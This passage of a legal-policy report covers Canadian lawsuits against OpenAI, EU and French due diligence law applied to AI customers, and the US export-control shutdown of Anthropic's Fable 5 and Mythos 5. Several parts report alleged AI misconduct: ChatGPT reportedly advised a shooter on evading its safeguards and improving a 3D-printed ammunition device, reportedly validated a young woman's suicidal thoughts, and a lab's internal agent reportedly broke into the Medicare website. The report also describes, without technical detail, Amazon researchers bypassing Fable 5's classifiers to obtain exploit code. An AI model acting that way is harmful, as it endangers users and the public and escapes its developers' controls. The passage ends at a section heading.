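The claimants' strongest argument for suing in California is that the decision they complain about was made there. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, gave this reason for suing there. Most of the evidence about the plant in the Bhopal case was in India, but the internal messages about Van Rootselaar's account and the people who designed ChatGPT's safeguards are more likely to be in San Francisco. The province's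 support for suing in California also weakens OpenAI's claim to be protecting British Columbia's interests.

OpenAI took the opposite position in Ontario, where Canadian news publishers had sued it for using their articles to train its models. It argued that the case belonged in the United States because the company was not located in Ontario and the training had taken place elsewhere. The Canadian Press' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025) reports that the court rejected this argument. The two positions are technically compatible, since a copyright case involves different evidence from a case about a shooting. But if courts accepted both, each group of Canadians would have to sue OpenAI in a different country from the one they chose.

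If the cases stay in California, the judge will still have to decide which law applies. The families can use *Hurtado* to argue that Canada's limits on damages were not meant to protect an American company. OpenAI can use *McCann* to argue that British Columbia's law should govern a shooting in British Columbia. If OpenAI wins that argument, the families could lose much of the money they sued in California to recover.

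#### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn the police?

OpenAI has also argued, in a motion to dismiss filed in the autumn, that it owed the victims no duty. A less redacted version of the motion became public on 7 December, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. California has required psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a student had told his therapist that he planned to kill a young woman and then did so. OpenAI says it has no such "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It has used a similar defence in a Florida case over a university shooting.

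The comparison with therapists does not help the claimants much. A therapist knows the patient and has professional training, and the duty covers a victim the therapist can readily identify. OpenAI had a stranger's messages, and the public evidence does not make clear whether she had named a target. But OpenAI was worried enough to ban her, and a phone call would have taken very little effort. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

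A broad duty to warn would cause problems in other countries. A lab that had to report every user who seemed dangerous would report many people who were writing fiction or describing passing thoughts. In a country that jails dissidents, a report could put the user in more danger than anyone else, though this is much less of a concern in Canada. A court could limit the duty to credible threats of serious violence and let the lab consider how the local police were likely to behave.

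The claimants may do better by focusing on what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot advised her on getting around its safeguards and on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If so, ChatGPT may have added to the danger, and the claimants would not have to rely only on OpenAI's silence. OpenAI replies that the claimants have quoted the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but a jury could still find OpenAI negligent because of a few harmful answers.

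By early December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on the choice of court or the duty to warn. On 3 December she rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret, apart from narrow exceptions such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. OpenAI was still refusing to give the province the chat history in September, but by December the province had attached the complete logs to its complaint.

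#### A lawsuit by a user's mother

Another Canadian case raises different problems because the person who died was the user. In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports her claim that the chatbot validated Alice's thoughts instead of telling her to seek help. Alice had allegedly mentioned suicide to it more than a dozen times.

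Carrier does not need to prove that OpenAI should have controlled a third party, since she says the product itself was defective. OpenAI may point to the terms Alice accepted, but California courts do not usually hold relatives who sue for their own loss to a dead person's arbitration agreement.

Her case could still fail over which court should hear it. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), families from Norway and Sweden sued a Californian company over heart valves it had designed and made there. The California Supreme Court agreed to put the cases on hold so that the families could sue in Scandinavia, where the patients had received the valves and their treatment. The judges thought trials in California would add little to the pressure on companies to make safe products. OpenAI could make the same argument about a chatbot designed in San Francisco and used in Canada.

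Besides damages, Carrier wants the court to order OpenAI to turn on a range of safeguards by default, according to *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026), a statement by Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the groups representing her. OpenAI could treat damages as a cost of doing business, but it would have to obey such an order, and the easiest way to do so might be to change ChatGPT for users in every country.

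## Do due diligence laws cover what customers do with a model?

A due diligence law requires a company to look for harm its business may cause, at home and abroad, and to try to prevent it. Most negligence claims, by contrast, begin after an injury. France passed a broad due diligence law in 2017, Germany in 2021 and the European Union in 2024. All three laws turn parts of the voluntary UN Guiding Principles into legal duties.

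Legislators wrote due diligence laws mainly with factories and mines in mind. In France, they repeatedly cited the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building that housed clothing workshops for international brands, according to a Paris civil court ruling, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 25 Juin 2026* (2026). The collapse killed more than 1,000 people. Because of this focus on factories and mines, the laws cover a company's suppliers in detail and its customers much less.

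### How the laws work

The EU's version is the most detailed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, tells member states to pass laws that require large companies to take five steps:

1. **Map the risks.** The company surveys its own operations, its subsidiaries and certain business partners to find where serious harm is most likely, then examines those areas closely.
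2. **Act on them.** It must try to prevent or reduce the harm, starting with the most severe and most likely. It may have to change how it designs or distributes a product, or get a partner to accept a code of conduct and then check that the partner follows it. As a last resort it must suspend the relationship where the contract's governing law allows, unless that would clearly do more harm.
3. **Hear complaints.** People affected, groups that represent them and trade unions can complain, and the company must give reasons for its answer.
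4. **Review and report.** The company reviews its measures at least every five years and publishes an annual statement, unless it already reports under the EU's sustainability reporting rules.
5. **Answer to a regulator or court.** A national regulator can demand information, order the company to stop a breach and fine it. Injured people can sue under national law.

France relies on its courts to enforce its law, which has no regulator. A company must publish a "vigilance plan" with a risk map, checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, preventive measures, an alert system and a way to monitor results. Anyone with a legitimate interest can send the company a formal notice and, if the company has not complied within three months, ask a court to step in. People can also claim compensation for harm that a proper plan would have prevented. The law covers companies headquartered in France that have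 at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, including those of their subsidiaries.

In Germany, by contrast, a federal agency enforces the due diligence law and can impose fines, but a breach does not in itself entitle victims to compensation. The law applies to companies with headquarters or a branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees in the country. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to end the duty to report and limit fines to serious breaches.

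The EU cut back its directive before any company had to follow it. The changes became law in February 2026 as part of the "Omnibus", a package meant to reduce the burden of regulation on business.

| | Directive as adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover worldwide | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover worldwide |
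| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Companies must comply from | July 2027 to July 2029, largest first | 26 July 2029 |
| Liability to victims | An EU-wide rule made companies liable for intentional or negligent failures to prevent or end harm | Each member state's law decides whether a company is liable |
| Maximum fine | At least 5 percent of worldwide turnover | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

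The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) estimates that the new thresholds may exclude about 70 percent of the companies originally covered. The campaign group SOMO counts 2,907 companies still covered, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which have headquarters outside the EU.

The change to liability matters most to people outside Europe. The original directive required courts to apply its liability rule even if another country's law governed the rest of the case. The Omnibus deleted that requirement, so a Kenyan who sued in Europe over an injury in Kenya would usually have to rely on Kenyan law. It also deleted a provision that would have let trade unions and campaign groups sue on victims' behalf. Where the directive's rules apply, victims still have at least five years to sue, and a court can still order a company to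 hand over evidence.

### Which AI companies are large enough?

For a company from outside the EU, only turnover in the EU counts, not the number of employees. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) applies the original thresholds to the main American companies. Google's parent Alphabet reported $102 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Microsoft earns tens of billions of dollars a year in Europe. Both are far above even the new threshold.

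OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their EU turnover, but both are likely to exceed the directive's threshold of €1.5 billion (roughly $1.7 billion) if they keep growing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. At $20 billion, OpenAI would reach the threshold if about 9 percent of its sales were in the EU. Johnston cites a projection that Anthropic's revenue could reach $34.5 billion in 2027, in which case 5 percent would be enough. A company must exceed the threshold in two consecutive years, which for a start in July 2029 are probably 2026 and 2027.

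Mistral, as a French company, would be covered only if it had more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. It had several hundred employees at the start of 2026, too few even for the original directive.

| | French law | German law | EU directive from July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Probably not | Probably |
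| Anthropic | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Mistral | No | No | Only if it grows enormously |

The German column is based on Johnston's finding that Google had more than 2,500 employees in Germany and Microsoft about 3,000, while OpenAI and Anthropic were below the threshold. The French law could apply to an American group through a large French subsidiary, but none of the four companies appears to have one with 5,000 employees.

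Europe's laws therefore don't cover the continent's own frontier lab and will mostly affect American ones. Employee count is a reasonable measure for a carmaker but a poor one for an AI lab, because a few hundred people can build a model that millions use. The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2024 its government published a plan saying it expected companies to carry out human rights due diligence, but, as Johnston points out, nobody can enforce it.

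### Is a customer part of the "chain of activities"?

Even a company above the thresholds must examine only its own operations, its subsidiaries and the business partners in its "chain of activities". The European Union defines the supply side of that chain broadly, to include partners involved in extracting raw materials, making parts and "the development of the product or the service". Johnston argues that this covers both the hardware and the software behind a model. One of his examples is the low-paid workers in Kenya who processed violent text to help train ChatGPT.

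On the customers' side, the definition covers only the "distribution, transport and storage of a product" by partners working for the company or on its behalf. A Kenyan police force that uses a model to find dissidents is not distributing it for the company. The directive could therefore require OpenAI to consider the Kenyan workers who label its data, but not the dissidents whom the police find with the finished model.

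A cloud reseller is a harder case, because it arguably distributes the model for the lab. But this part of the definition refers only to products, while the part on suppliers also refers to services. A lab could argue that access to a model over the internet is a service, and so is not covered here. Even if that argument failed, the lab would only have to examine how the reseller distributes the model, not what the reseller's customers do with it.

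Claimants have a better argument when the model itself causes the harm. If a lab runs a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice, the lab's own computers produced the advice. The harm therefore arguably arises from the lab's own operations, which the directive covers separately from the chain of activities. The argument is even stronger for an agent that a lab uses internally, like the one that broke into the Medicare website, provided that the agent harms a right the directive protects.

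This argument weakens when a customer makes the harmful decision. The police force's requests also run on the lab's computers, but if that were enough for the law to cover them, the limit on downstream activities would have almost no effect on online services. A court would probably hesitate to undo a limit that legislators wrote so carefully. No court has had to decide this yet, since companies need not comply until 2029.

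The German law has a similar limit. Its definition of the supply chain covers the steps needed to make a product or provide a service, up to delivery to the final customer, so it excludes what the customer does next.

The EU must review its definition by July 2031. Member states can act sooner, because the directive lets them adopt more specific rules for particular products or services. France or Ireland could use this to require due diligence on how customers use AI models, although companies might challenge such a law as an attempt to get around the directive's limits.

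### What French courts have ordered

The French law covers risks "resulting from" the activities of a company, the companies it controls, and its regular suppliers and subcontractors. It does not mention customers either, but in June 2026 the Paris civil court held that it can cover what customers do with a product.

The first appeal ruling on the merits under the law concerned a narrower question, how detailed a plan must be. A trade union had sued La Poste, the French postal company. On 17 June 2025 the Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Premier arrêt au fond de la chambre 5-12* (2025), upheld a 2023 order requiring La Poste to complete four of the five parts of its plan. The risk map was too general to identify the most serious and likely risks, and La Poste could not show that it had worked out its alert system with the unions. La Poste had to rewrite the plan but paid no financial penalty, according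 to Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French "duty of vigilance"*.

The case about customers concerned TotalEnergies, the French oil and gas company. Campaign groups and local authorities complained about its plan in October 2018 and sued in January 2020. The case changed courts in 2022, and a judge dismissed it in 2023. An appeal court revived it in 2024 for four of the groups and the city of Paris. A separate case over the company's oil projects in Uganda and Tanzania failed on procedural grounds in February 2023.

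The plan included emissions from TotalEnergies' own operations, which were about 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. The company left out some 342 million tonnes, mostly from customers burning its oil and gas, and argued that it did not control those customers. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris rejected this argument on 25 June 2026. It reasoned that selling a barrel of oil inevitably leads to someone burning it, which releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide wherever and whenever that happens. TotalEnergies could also influence those emissions through its choice of investments and energy sources.

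According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' summary, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026), TotalEnergies has six months to add its customers' emissions to the plan, along with measures to address them. But the judges declined to dictate those measures or set a target for cutting emissions. They will return to the case on 21 January 2027, when the claimants believe the court could order something more specific, according to Inside Climate News' *French Oil Major Failed to Fulfill 'Vigilance' Duty on Climate*. TotalEnergies has appealed, as Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) reports, but must comply in the meantime.

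The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *TotalEnergies* (2026) suggests that the ruling could extend to any company whose customers produce significant emissions by using its products. Extending it to the misuse of AI would be a much bigger step. Oil produces emissions when customers use it as intended, but most people who use a chatbot harm nobody, and any damage depends heavily on who is using it and why. TotalEnergies objected that its customers' emissions depend on their own choices, and an AI lab could make that objection with more justification.

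A lab would find it harder than an oil company, though, to argue that it has no influence over its customers. TotalEnergies cannot stop a driver from burning petrol it has already sold, while a lab that runs its own model can refuse a request or close an account. The ruling would help claimants most where harmful use was close to certain, for example if a lab built a tool for a police force known to jail dissidents. A court that followed the TotalEnergies approach would probably order the lab to add the risk to its plan and propose a response, but would not cancel the contract.

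This reading of French law may not last. Member states must align their laws with the directive by July 2028, and the directive limits how far they can depart from its rules on identifying risks. The Paris court thought the Omnibus had left the basic duties of vigilance intact, but it was discussing climate change, not the directive's narrow treatment of customers.

### When selling surveillance technology requires a licence

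Another EU law, the 2021 dual-use regulation, focuses much more on what customers intend to do. It controls exports of items, including software, that have both civil and military uses. Companies need a licence to export anything on its list. Article 5 adds what Mondaq calls a "catch-all" clause for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, because the technology changes faster than the list.

Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence once its government tells it that an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If the exporter learns of such a purpose through its own checks, it must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a purpose.

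An ordinary chatbot would almost certainly not qualify. The regulation covers items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, and its introductory text, reproduced by Lexaris, generally excludes products for purely commercial uses such as marketing or network security. A model trained on police files to identify members of the opposition would be much more likely to qualify.

Article 5 also applies only to exports from the EU. It could cover exports by Mistral, or by a European company that built a surveillance tool on an American model, but not a model that OpenAI supplied directly from the United States.

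It is hard to tell how often governments have used Article 5, because the totals in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) do not separate Article 5 cases from those involving listed items. The report counts 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, including 233 for telecommunications interception systems. Governments granted 293 licences and refused 13 that year, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023. They approve the great majority of applications, even for technology designed for spying.

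Once a government has authorised the export of a controlled product, the due diligence directive no longer covers the product's distribution. Export control law and the directive are supposed to complement each other, but this exception makes oversight of distribution depend heavily on how carefully officials examined the licence application.

### How much can a lab know about its customers?

The main objection to making labs responsible for how customers use their models is that labs sell a general-purpose tool and cannot know what every customer does with it. The same request to summarise a list of names may come from a wedding planner or the secret police, and labs with hundreds of millions of users cannot investigate each one.

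Labs already look for misuse, and sometimes they find the kind that human rights groups fear. In its October 2025 report on malicious uses of AI, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could see the request because it ran the model, even though it does not officially offer ChatGPT in China.

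Due diligence laws also require less than the objection implies. The European Union's directive requires only measures that are "reasonably available to the company", and the Paris court described the French duty as one of effort, not of results. A lab would have to identify the uses most likely to cause serious harm, look for them and respond to what it found, but it would not have to predict every crime. Because the directive covers harm that a company identified or should have identified, a lab could not avoid responsibility by choosing not to look.

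The objection is much stronger when the lab doesn't run the model, because it may then be unable to see how customers use it. In those cases, a sensible duty would apply before customers get the model. A lab could make a reseller agree to investigate abuse, ask a ministry what it wants the model for before signing a contract, and test an open-weight model for dangerous uses before releasing it.

Monitoring can harm the people it is meant to protect. A system that detects a police officer searching for dissidents also reads the dissidents' own conversations, and a government may demand the records. Labs could limit this risk by monitoring government customers first, since they are few, usually sign contracts and can do far more damage than a typical user.

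## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models?

Due diligence laws rely on companies to investigate their own business, whereas export controls let a government require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or people. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, the San Francisco lab behind the Claude chatbot. Within hours Anthropic had switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

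### How the shutdown came about

US officials had tried to limit access to Anthropic's models before. Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model, which it warned was unusually good at hacking. In spring 2026 the White House opposed giving more civilian organisations access to an early version, Mythos Preview, while the National Security Agency kept using it. Officials later urged banks to adopt the technology. At the time, no export control covered access to the model.

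On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security, which directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Labs could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early (S&P Global, 2026). The order expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

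A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Reuters cited a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

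At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company that it now needed a licence to send either model to another country or transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Under the export regulations, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff.

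The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from particular countries. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and Spencer Fane estimates that it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, announced that the company was removing both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

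*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. American customers had more reason to complain once they lost access too. But Anthropic had no obvious quick alternative. It could not safely have kept the models on for American businesses alone, because many of them employ foreigners.

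### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The more dangerous version of the model therefore came back first. That makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using it, since officials had approved only a few organisations and knew who they were.

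On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He set no criteria for doing so and promised Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

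In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised designated government bodies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to dedicate staff and computing power to joint research and to report serious safeguard failures quickly. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious such failures are. The draft scale has four criteria: how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

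Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a fragile truce. Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad. When Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been lifted, it was still working with the government to expand access to foreign members of Project Glasswing.

### What was the government afraid of?

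The dispute began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered and how Anthropic had responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the fullest public version of the government's case, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass could enable the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. A senior official was blunter in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'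 triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Anthropic's behaviour had damaged the government's trust in it.

In his letter, Lutnick gave a somewhat different reason, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The two reasons are compatible, because a hostile intelligence service could also use a bypass. But neither explains why a hospital in Canada had to lose access.

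Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help without using an American model.

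Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, and the government has not published any evidence against it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weak.

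The government had a better argument that did not depend on this particular technique. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated ordinary users from the abilities of Mythos 5. An outsider had found a gap in them within days of the launch, and the next one might be worse. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But this argument would still have applied on 30 June, when the government let Fable 5 return, and it applies to other labs' models too. Anthropic said that a general standard of pulling models over one narrow flaw would essentially stop all new releases.

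Anthropic made a fairly limited change. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government may have wanted the commitments on future models at least as much as this fix.

It is still unclear whether Anthropic refused to act before the letter arrived. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns, whether they had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and whether they had shown it the evidence (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The answers matter because the same officials were already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military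 uses of its models, and some observers suspected the officials of retaliation.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision at a House hearing. He would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his office had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

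### The legal basis for the letter

The government normally controls exports by publishing rules about particular products, destinations or customers. Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence from then on. His department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that those letters concerned specific customers and often came before a broader public rule. By contrast, the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

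Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The next part of the section sets out a process for identifying such technologies, which includes consulting other agencies and notifying the public. The four House members asked whether Lutnick had followed that process.

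Kessler's answer at the July hearing was incomplete. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve is-informed letters. That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether his department could treat the two models as an emerging technology without first following the process in section 4817.

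The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, is more clearly linked to is-informed letters. It lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about this risk, but finds no precedent for using the provision to control all foreign persons' access, regardless of country or purpose.

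The department could defend the ban's wide scope as a precaution. A Russian officer can open an account in Canada under a false name, so a ban on Russian users alone would be easy to evade. This argument would be stronger if the department had first tried a narrower measure, such as requiring Anthropic to verify customers' identities. The global ban also blocked many people whom Anthropic could easily have identified, including its own employees.

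### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply only if something is exported or transferred. The 2018 Act defines an export as sending an item out of the United States in any manner, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a "deemed export", because the law treats it as a shipment to the person's home country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the company may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to India.

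When someone in Nairobi uses Fable 5, only questions and answers cross the border. The government could argue that the export is the model's weights, the answers it gives, or the use of the model itself, and each theory covers different people.

| What counts as the export | Whom the control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with the weights, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
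| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking software | Lutnick named no such answers and no such items |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The department has treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the models' weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. He thinks the law arguably covers dangerous answers as well, since the regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using controlled items. Under that theory, an answer explaining how to operate a controlled hacking tool could be an export, but a recipe or a translated letter could not. A ban on all foreign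 use would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

The government's order went further than either of these theories by controlling access itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the regulations do not support this. The department explained in a 2016 rule that technology is released only when it is actually revealed to someone, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

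The department might answer that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the regulations already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, which computers can run but people find very hard to read, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that programmers wrote. One person's questions also reveal very little of a model, so distillation is a better reason to block accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of questions than to treat each user as an importer of the model.

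Anthropic's legal case would also have had a weakness. The regulations exempt software that a company has already distributed widely to the public, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have used this exemption. But the company would have had difficulty arguing both that it had distributed its software to the public and that its users never receive it.

#### What the department used to tell cloud companies

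The order also conflicted with the department's earlier advice to companies, published in three opinions on how export law applies to cloud computing. The 2009 opinion treated supplying computing power over a network as a service. The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign employees who maintain a cloud company's systems, and the 2014 opinion with software that customers use online without downloading it. According to Mayer Brown, the department's consistent view was that remote access is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on the department's website when the firm wrote about them at the end of June.

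Thousands of companies had relied on these opinions. If remote use counted as an export, a firm that let a foreign employee log in to controlled design software might have needed a licence for years without knowing it. The opinions do not stop the department from changing its position, however, and online spreadsheets are much less dangerous than an AI model with the abilities of a skilled hacker. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and their customers were worried about how far the government would take the new approach.

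The department's regulations already restrict services that Americans provide to military intelligence bodies in China, Russia and some other countries, so it could have ordered Anthropic to cut off only those bodies, without claiming that access to a model is an export. This narrower order would have been easier to defend in court, but it would not have applied to Canadian programmers or British researchers.

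#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on this gap before the dispute began. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled item through a network connection, including the internet, as Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* explains. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate banking committee, which already had a matching bill from Senator David McCormick, and was still there in August.

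The bill helps both sides of the legal argument a little. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that Congress thinks the department needs a new law to control remote access. The government could reply that Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency already has, and that a bill passed by one chamber does not change the law, so courts tend to give unfinished bills little weight. The department's own opinions are stronger evidence against the letter.

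If the bill became law, the department would no longer have to describe a conversation with a chatbot as a shipment, and could write rules for remote access that distinguished between countries, customers and levels of ability. But the bill would not require such rules, and a future Commerce Secretary could still send a private letter covering every foreigner at once.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

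Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. The company asked a judge to cancel the order and said it would also seek a temporary block. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

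Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", like books or films. Congress has barred the president from using the main economic sanctions law to restrict trade in such materials. Lutnick had cited export law rather than the sanctions law, so this protection was less useful to Legion.

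Legion would also have had limited grounds for a court challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review of federal agencies. A company usually has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it gave poor reasons or ignored evidence. Legion's argument about remote access was of the right kind, because it concerned what the Act allows.

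No judge ruled on the argument. Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion. No adverse ruling therefore prevents the government from sending another such letter, and if it withdraws that letter within a few weeks, the next lawsuit may also end without a ruling. A lab also has good reason not to sue, since it needs the goodwill of the officials who can restore its access to customers.

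### Is this a licensing system?

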